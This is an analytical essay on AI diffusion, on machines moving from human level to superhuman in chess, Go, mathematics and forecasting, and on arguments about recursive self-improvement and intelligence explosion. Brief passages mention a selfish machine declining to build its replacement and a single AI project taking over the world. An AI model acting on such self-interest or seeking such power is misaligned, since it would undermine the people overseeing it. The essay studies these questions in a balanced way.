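Reorganising work is also slow where mistakes do little harm. Employees carry much of an organisation's knowledge in their heads, and nobody has written it down in a form that AI could learn from. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive data with AI companies, or the law may forbid it. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, therefore has to learn for itself how to use AI.

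The fourth barrier is turning a capable model into a useful product. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge more than the judgement that lawyers need. Narayanan (2026) reports in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his team tested models released by three leading AI companies over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically over that period, but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, succeeds 70 percent of the time. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, a firm can limit it to those, but if it might fail at any task, somebody must check everything it does.

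Some of these barriers will last longer than others. Epic's mistake was a flaw in testing, and developers can learn to catch such flaws, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Models could also become more reliable. But a clinical trial that follows thousands of patients takes years no matter how capable the AI that designed the drug, and only a legislature can amend a law.

### What they have changed since 2025

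In his July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference, Narayanan still thought that adaptation, in which organisations and whole industries restructure, would take decades and had not really begun even in software engineering. He and Kapoor had made a related case in June in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. In a passage that Willison quotes, they argue that if AI has not caused mass layoffs in a profession with so few regulatory barriers, most other professions are probably even safer.

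Part of their explanation is that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a project would still take two-thirds as long, so engineers would be 1.5 times as productive. This limit holds only while AI can't do the other two-thirds. Narayanan says that AI is not shrinking those parts of the job, and that they may even be growing.

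Narayanan's view of recursive self-improvement has changed more. In 2025 he and Kapoor judged that the field was nowhere close to it, but in the talk he called it "achievable in the lab". *AI as Normal Technology* claimed that its argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, but Narayanan now says that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He does not expect such an event to put people out of work suddenly, because the obstacles to using AI would remain.

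### Whether AI can avoid electricity's delays

Factories waited decades for cheap power and machines with built-in motors, while AI reaches people through computers and networks they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this instant access has probably sped up diffusion only slightly, because people still have to learn what the tools are good for. They point out that in the 1990s many people tried the internet at work or at a friend's house while waiting for computers to become cheaper, so they had some practice by the time they bought one. In their view, AI adoption feels faster than it is because everyone gets access at once and must keep deciding whether to use it.

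"Slightly" seems too weak, because most of the lag in factories came before cheap power was available. A technology that starts with its network in place may avoid much of that delay. AI suppliers still have to build data centres, which customers pay for through the price of each use. About 20 percent of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI.

AI agents might also do some of the reorganising themselves. Software shows early signs of this: 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one product or feature because they could build it with AI coding agents. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan himself foresees company heads handing most big decisions to AI systems. A system that could run a company could presumably plan the company's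 reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that, even with a plan, someone still has to retrain staff, settle who is responsible for errors and persuade regulators, and that a firm that distrusts AI with small tasks is unlikely to let it redesign the business.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to measure how many people use AI or how deeply they use it. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Gallup's figures for daily use show that use is deepening faster among employees in general, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms now use AI. The evidence for slow diffusion is therefore strongest in medicine and similar fields, and weakest in the industries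 closest to AI development.

### AI companies as their own first users

For a software intelligence explosion, the important adopters are the few companies that build AI, and they can use their own models before turning them into products. The barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are much lower there. A failed experiment on a new model usually wastes computing time rather than endangering a patient's life, and no regulator has to approve each one. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, nobody can speed up diffusion through society just by buying more chips. AI research depends much more on things that chips can speed up.

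AI companies may still find that their systems can't choose good research questions or judge the results. That would be a limit on what AI can do, which surveys of adoption in shops and hospitals don't measure. Low adoption across the economy is therefore almost no evidence against rapid progress inside these companies.

Slow adoption could still hold back AI research by limiting its funding. AI companies buy computing power with revenue from customers and capital from investors who expect more revenue later. Global investment related to AI will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to Lichtenberg, and spending on AI hardware in the United States is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 percent of the economy's output. Carollo and colleagues attribute the boom in data centres to both current and expected demand. The Next Web argues that spending on this scale makes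 sense only if customers eventually become more productive. If most companies still see no effect on profits in a few years, they may cut their AI budgets, and investors may refuse to pay for the next generation of data centres.

However, AI companies could earn enough revenue from a small number of heavy users, such as software firms that run many agents all day, even if most businesses hardly used AI. Investors can also pay for capacity years before customers need it, as they are doing now.

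The effect of losing funding would depend on when it happened. A software intelligence explosion by definition needs no new chips, so one could still happen on the chips already installed if investors stopped paying for data centres. Weak demand might even free more of those chips for research, as long as an AI company could still pay its electricity bills and rent. But if AI research needs many more years of growing computing power before it can accelerate by itself, someone has to pay for that growth, and disappointing sales could delay or prevent the acceleration.

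## How fast machines have moved from human level to superhuman in single skills

The closest evidence on how long AI would stay near human level before passing it comes from single skills, not adoption figures. In the cases that researchers have dated, machines took between three and about fifty years to go from a beginner's level to beyond the best person. If it had always taken decades, people could expect a long period in which machines were roughly their equals.

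### Games and image recognition

Chess has the longest record and the best measure. Players have Elo ratings based on their results, and the gap between two ratings predicts what share of the points the stronger player should win. A beginner rates about 800, and the highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800, though this figure comes from a chart that gives no source. The computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match did not make it the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, about 49 years after the first complete program.

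Chess programs then kept improving. By July 2020 the best one had a rating of 3558, which implies that it would score about 98 percent of the points in a match against the Rybka of 2006. On these figures, programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best humans, gaining an average of 43 rating points a year before and 47 a year afterwards. A program that plays better chess is no better at designing chess programs, so there was no feedback to speed up progress.

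Programs that play Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, took more than 30 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beating the top-ranked player. The first Go program dates from 1968, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. The early dates are informed guesses, because Go programs seldom played in tournaments that would have given them ratings. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. By October a new version, which had learned only by playing against itself, could win 89 games out of 100 against the May version. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months. Chess programs, at their average pace, took nearly eight years to gain as much.

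In image recognition, machines apparently took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to superhuman. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in its annual contest a program could make five guesses about what each photograph showed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimated the level of an untrained person from five people, whose error rates ranged from 11 to 26 percent. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 percent, which was better than the median of those five. In 2015 another network reached 4.5 percent, beating the best human result on record, 5.1 percent.

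That human record came from one of two people who had practised the task for a study. Nobody labels photographs competitively, so a person who trained as hard as a chess master might do much better, and machines would then have taken longer to surpass people. The contest also made the machines look better than they were in practical use. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still outperformed object recognition models in real-world applications, although the models did well on existing datasets, including some that researchers had designed to be difficult.

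The table adds StarCraft, a video game of military strategy, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

| Skill | Beginner level | Best human level | Years | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | Elo ratings |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | Games against the top player and between versions |
| StarCraft | 1998 | About 2019 (high professional level only) | About 21 | Games between people and programs |
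| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Error rates of five novices and one trained person |

Part of the variation comes from the range of human skill, which is wider in some tasks than in others. Chess and Go masters train from childhood, which makes them far better than beginners, whereas the trained ImageNet annotator was only moderately better than people trying the task for the first time. Effort and computing power also differed. During some of the years in the table, few people worked on the problem and computers were thousands of times slower than later ones.

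### Mathematics and physics

In mathematics, AI went from a school contest to the most famous open problem in the subject in sixteen months. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best secondary-school students six problems over two days. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores a year later. *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, 2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. The contest can't measure ability beyond a perfect score, so after that only harder problems could show whether AI was still improving.

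Research problems are much harder, because nobody knows in advance which method will work or whether the statement is true. In September 2026 OpenAI released its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and in October it released 377 more results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that it got little attention because Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero.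 These points govern how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. He did not publish an ordinary paper, explaining that prose versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted the wording. Several independent programs then checked the logic, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument.

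Mathematicians can therefore be sure that the hypothesis is true long before they understand why. It is less clear what the proof shows about AI working alone, because Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. The proof is most fairly credited to a mathematician working with AI, and no mathematician had managed it in 167 years. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what AI can do without such guidance, but they include only successes, not the problems the system tried and failed to solve.

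According to a Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems, by late November 2026 nobody had settled P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture or the mass gap half of the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI had published partial results on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers had never been published. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. This suggests the model was at least as accurate as experts on this kind of work. It was also far cheaper, since a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. But every problem was well defined, so the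 test did not cover another part of a physicist's job, deciding which calculations are worth doing.

### Why checkable tasks came first

All these skills have a definite test of success that is easy to apply. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. The record consists almost entirely of such skills because these tests let researchers date the move from human level to superhuman. The tests also make the skills easier to learn, since a developer can train a system on millions of attempts without a person judging each one. The move therefore probably took less time in these skills than it would in abilities such as managing a team or treating a chronic illness, where good and bad decisions may look alike for years.

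*AI as Normal Technology* contrasts two systems that improved through similar feedback loops. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, given only the rules and enough computing power. With self-driving cars, better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data for improving the software. This loop took more than two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone, so developers had to expand the trials cautiously. The paper also argues that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complex work of a profession.

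AI research falls between these cases. Chan and colleagues noted that success in it is often easy to measure, which makes it more like chess than driving. But an experiment that needs weeks of computing time can't be repeated millions of times in an afternoon, as a chess game can.

A fast move from human level to superhuman also isn't evidence that AI caused progress to accelerate. People designed AlphaGo's learning method and decided how much computing power to give it. The program produced its own training games, which is a kind of feedback, but it couldn't invent a better way of learning from them. In mathematics, AI may have contributed to the rapid progress, since it already wrote much of the code at the leading companies by 2026. Larger computers and more staff also contributed, and mathematics scores don't show how much of the progress came from each. Tests of AI on AI research tasks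 provide more direct evidence of whether AI is accelerating progress.

The record is evidence against the idea that machines naturally stall at human level. Where success was easy to check, they usually passed the best people without pausing, and going from nearly as good to clearly better could take only months, as it did in Go.

### Whether people are near the ceiling in persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess but expect it to be rare, because they think that people are already near the limit in many other tasks and that the remaining errors come from chance. They predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". A test of these predictions would need to compare AI with trained humans, "particularly teams of humans and especially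 if augmented with simple automated tools".

They also admitted that the wording leaves some room for dispute, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. An AI that persuades more people only because it never gets tired might not count against them. That reading would be generous, because a persuader that never tires could be dangerous for that very reason.

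In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The study still doesn't test the prediction as written. People give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Donating does cost money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in 2025 that a donation is not clearly an act against self-interest, because people often donate voluntarily. They were discussing an earlier experiment in which an AI tried to get participants to give a £20 bonus to charity.

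However, the result undermines their reason for the prediction. If professional canvassers were close to the limit of persuasion, no system could have done nearly three times as well. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people are much harder to persuade when they have something serious to lose, so the advantage would shrink or disappear. That is possible, but it is a different argument from the one about chance and irreducible error. It will also be hard to test, because researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into harming themselves. Better evidence may have to come from records of fraud.

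### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is easier to test because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI "bots" and professional forecasters assign probabilities to the same questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method for early 2026. Metaculus chose ten professionals for their past accuracy and the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. It then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast and compared the teams on 99 questions.

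For a yes-or-no question on which the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

If the bots gave the event 60 percent and the professionals 70 percent, the bots score about −15. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table gives the bots' average score per question, with the latest figure from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

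| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3 percent, far too small to distinguish from luck. Only the best bots had caught up, since a team of all 274 would have scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, down from nine in spring.

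The two sides are about level in other comparisons too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them, so the Metaculus tournaments are better evidence.

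In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot led the summer Cup on 20 August, while the competition was still running. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks they are close, though he works with the company whose AI came third in spring.

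The professionals in the Metaculus tournament fit Narayanan and Kapoor's wording well, because they could see and discuss one another's forecasts and had three days for each question. The questions fit less well, because they included petrol prices, car deliveries and global temperatures as well as elections and geopolitics. Bots might be ahead of people on prices but behind them on wars, and we couldn't tell this from the average.

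The essay's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has matched trained teams but not meaningfully outperformed them. oliviahelens thought events had already falsified the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon would, but this was at least premature for forecasting. Still, a tie does not show that people are close to the best possible performance. Rybka was also roughly level with the best chess players around 2006, before it surpassed them.

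Prediction markets, which pool the judgement of many people, often do little better than simple statistical models. This may not mean that forecasting is near its ceiling, because the models can themselves include human forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives the example of film revenues, where markets improved on a simple model by only 6 percent. The model used the number of screens each film would open on and how often people had searched for it on Google. Cinemas choose the number of screens partly by guessing how popular a film will be, so the model already included a good deal of human forecasting, and the small improvement on it doesn't show how much a much better forecaster could add.

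Future tournaments could settle the matter if the bots' score either stays near zero or climbs well above it. A small lead would be harder to detect. The spring 2026 tournament had 99 questions, which gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Detecting a one-point lead would take around 1,300 questions if the results varied as much as they did then.

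## The argument that AI would improve itself, and the objections

The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the idea that being good at designing AI would help a system design better AI, whereas being good at chess doesn't help a program design a better chess program. Most critics of the argument accept that AI could help improve AI, but they doubt that the gains would stay large long enough to leave people far behind.

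### Good's argument

I. J. Good described the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), three years before the article that made it famous. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, engineers could then build one with the potential of a human baby, and for slightly more, one with the potential of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to then undergo an "explosive" development, far faster than in any science before, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but more likely did not.

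Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reduced the argument to a few sentences. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
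4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore "explode" and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

Step 4 needs more support than Good gave it, because a machine might design better than people do and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers (2010) provides that support in *The Singularity* by pointing out that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then the machine, as a better designer than people, could improve on any machine people can design, including itself. This shows that it could design a better machine, but not how much better.

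### From human level to far beyond it

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, divided the argument into stages. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
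2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. One could therefore accept all three premises and still reject the claim that an intelligence explosion would fit years of progress into months.

To support premise 1, Chalmers pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who can plan, should manage it faster. Whether premise 2 holds depends on the method used to build the AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the method to get geniuses, and a perfect copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is easier to extend, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. They used machine learning to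 build today's leading systems, so premise 2 looks stronger now than in 2010.

All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy, a lack of desire or a ban. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were a lack of desire and deliberate prevention. Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told Chalmers they thought the US government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. If governments did stop the research, there would be no explosion, but that would not refute the argument.

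### Whether better minds are proportionately better designers

Premise 3 depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the total increase never exceeds about 21 percent. Good's five steps are compatible with either result.

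Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one kind of system, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. His main evidence is that small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also objects that relying on it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right. Chalmers's better defence is that machines that think much faster than people could get through many generations in the time people need for one,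 even if each generation gains less than the last.

Chalmers also noted that an argument about proportionate increases in intelligence can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale. He therefore restated it without the word "intelligence". The new version requires only some ability, such as programming, that improves the ability to create systems with more of it, and a link between that ability and the others people care about.

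### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treated AI self-improvement as an investment. An AI can use its thinking to find better algorithms or get more computing power, and either one lets it think more or better. Yudkowsky argued that the outcome depends on the size of this return.

He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would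 have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Timing matters for AI in the same way. A system that must wait for a new chip factory before it can improve resembles Fermi's reactor, while one that can rewrite its own software is closer to the faster case. Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of copies of a brilliant scientist achieve little more than one.
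- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress.
- In an "explosion", k is far above 1 even without slow investments such as factories, and one system may pull away from everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought an explosion likely. Part of his evidence was that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also weak evidence about AI, because what is difficult for natural selection may be quite different from what is difficult for engineers.

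Nick Bostrom put the same question into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one point. Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 100, does all the research on itself and each year supplies effort equal to its intelligence. If recalcitrance starts at 10, the AI gains 100 ÷ 10 = 10 points in the first year. The table shows three ways this could continue, with the gain recalculated once a year.

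| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 100 | 150 | 200 | 230 |
| Stays at 10 | 100 | 161 | 259 | 345 |
| Falls in proportion | 100 | 180 | 613 | 5,830 |

Fully automated research does not have to accelerate, as the top row shows. There the AI does all the work and becomes more than twice as intelligent, but it never gains more than 10 points a year.

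In Bostrom's best-known example, which he offered only as an illustration, recalcitrance falls. A roughly constant human effort has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months when the system begins to contribute as much as the humans. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months. Thorstad objects that the trend behind the example, the steady improvement of computer chips, required far more research effort over time, so recalcitrance was rising.

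Bostrom also thought that recalcitrance might drop around human level, because a new system could quickly read the whole internet or move to more computers. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of his chapter, one commenter asked why a system that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers have since trained language models on much of the internet, long before the models could match experts, so most of that easy gain is probably gone.

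### One breakthrough or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson debated these ideas with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that whatever drove past progress had always stayed almost unchanged itself. Natural selection shaped genes, but genes rarely altered how natural selection worked, and science advanced while the human brain stayed the same. An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no such fixed part, so he saw no reason to expect its progress to follow earlier growth curves.

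Hanson replied that this theory fits history badly. Growth sped up by similar amounts with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. If changes in how people think caused the biggest accelerations, writing should have caused the one that came with farming, but few early farmers could write, and writing didn't help them much. Yudkowsky answered that farming fed more people, who together could do more thinking and eventually built the cities where writing began. Three accelerations are too few to decide between these accounts. Hanson's other point is harder to dismiss, because a system that can rewrite itself may still be unable to identify which changes would be improvements.

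He also argues in *How Different AGI Software* that most innovation consists of many small gains from practice, and that large breakthroughs are rare. A single firm can leap ahead with one good product, but a human-level AI would need as wide a range of abilities as a nation's economy, and nations grow steadily because no single invention matters much to them. A reader's comment on the essay gives an example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program had gained about 400 rating points in a year, with a couple of changes adding 80 each and many others adding only a little.

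Hanson mainly rejects a "local" explosion, in which one small team finds a secret design and soon outperforms the rest of the world. In *The Age of Em*, he compares this to a "super-villain comic book plot" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He does not reject rapid change. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that the world economy would double every one to twelve months once computers could run copies of human minds. His argument is therefore evidence against one project taking over the world, but it does little to rule out a sudden acceleration across the whole AI industry.

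The leading AI companies match neither side's picture closely. They have large staffs and enormous computing budgets, unlike the small team in the local scenario, but there are only a few of them and they keep much of their work secret. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of whose predictions had done better, one contributor thought Hanson was closer to right about the importance of human knowledge, because the most useful systems had learned largely by imitating human experts.

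### Weaker systems first

Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018 on the grounds that inventors usually build a poor version of a machine before a good one. Before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will have one that is mediocre at it. Companies will use the mediocre one, so progress will already be fast when the excellent one arrives, and the excellent one will make less difference.

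Human evolution seems to be evidence against this. Human brains are not enormously different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a civilisation. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent technology. AI developers select for useful abilities at every stage, so they are less likely to leave such a large gain undiscovered until the last moment.

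Yudkowsky argued the opposite in 2008, in a passage that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes. He thought improvement that feeds on itself should either stop quickly or "go FOOM", his word for an explosion, because anything in between would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

The arithmetic of the reactor shows how both could be partly right. When k is below 1, a reactor multiplies the neutrons supplied from outside by 1 ÷ (1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. An AI that could not keep improving alone might likewise multiply the work of human researchers, so progress would speed up visibly before it became self-sustaining. Fermi pulled out the control rod a few inches at a time, and the neutron level rose and settled after each pull until the last, when it kept rising. But if AI's k went from 0.9 to 1.1 within a few months,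 people would have little time to notice.

Events so far favour Christiano, since AI wrote most of the code at leading AI companies before it could do all of their research. But gradual change can still be fast, and even Christiano's "slow takeoff" has world output doubling over four years.

### Individual minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the idea that an isolated mind could make itself more intelligent. In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence develops in a particular body, environment and culture and works well only there. People with exceptional IQs seldom achieve exceptional things, which suggests that circumstances limit them more than their brains do. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Chollet thought civilisation already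 improves itself through these, yet scientific progress has stayed roughly steady even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which belongs to an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology. Human intelligence has changed little, so the great growth in what people can do must have come mostly from techne.

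But culture does not help every brain equally. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky suggested that chimpanzees would not get far if told to test their ideas by experiment. AI systems also don't have to build a culture from nothing, because they learn from human writing, use human software and can pass what they find to other copies. Chollet's argument is strong against a machine that improves itself alone, but much weaker against thousands of AI systems working inside a research company, which already has the tools, records and colleagues that he thinks a mind needs.

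Two works from 2026 also compare superintelligence with groups rather than a single mind. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence has always been social, and that the next explosion would look more like a growing city of people and AI agents than one giant brain. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with thousands of experts working together for years, whereas Chalmers compared its lead over humans to a person's lead over a mouse. A large organisation is a much harder standard to beat than one person, but many copies of a human-level system might reach it without any copy being a genius. Organisations can also duplicate work and coordinate poorly, so a thousand times as many AI researchers would probably not make a thousand times as much progress.

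### How long the growth could last

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence. He objects to the assumption that they would then keep improving faster and faster until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that fast growth often ends. In 1960, when world population growth was accelerating, one model implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

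He gives several reasons why AI could follow a similar course. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further discovery tends to take more work. Replacing the researchers with machines doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself. One slow step can hold back the whole process, and energy and the laws of physics also set limits.

Defenders can accept all this and still expect an acceleration. Harder ideas slow research down only if the difficulty grows faster than the effort, and AI could greatly increase the effort. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already allow for ideas getting harder to find, and that diminishing returns may not be a serious problem for research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. An explosion that fitted ten years of progress into one would still be a big jump, but it would require much less growth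 than the one he argues against.

Thorstad's most original objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

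The result for chess and Go depends on the scale, however. A player with a lead of 400 Elo points is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with a lead of 800 a hundred times as much. If a program gains 40 Elo points every year, its rating therefore grows linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. Because of this measurement problem, which Chalmers noticed, Thorstad can't use Elo ratings to show that intelligence grows slowly, and defenders can't cite a steep curve as evidence without explaining why its scale is the right one.

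### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the whole debate should focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence, which has no definition clear enough to compare species. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, AI is another such tool, so it can make people more powerful without becoming powerful itself.

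In Chalmers's terms, they doubt the link between abilities. AI might rapidly get better at designing AI without improving as much at running a company or winning a war. Chalmers agreed that the strength of such links was an open question, but thought a system good at design could create other systems with the abilities it lacked.

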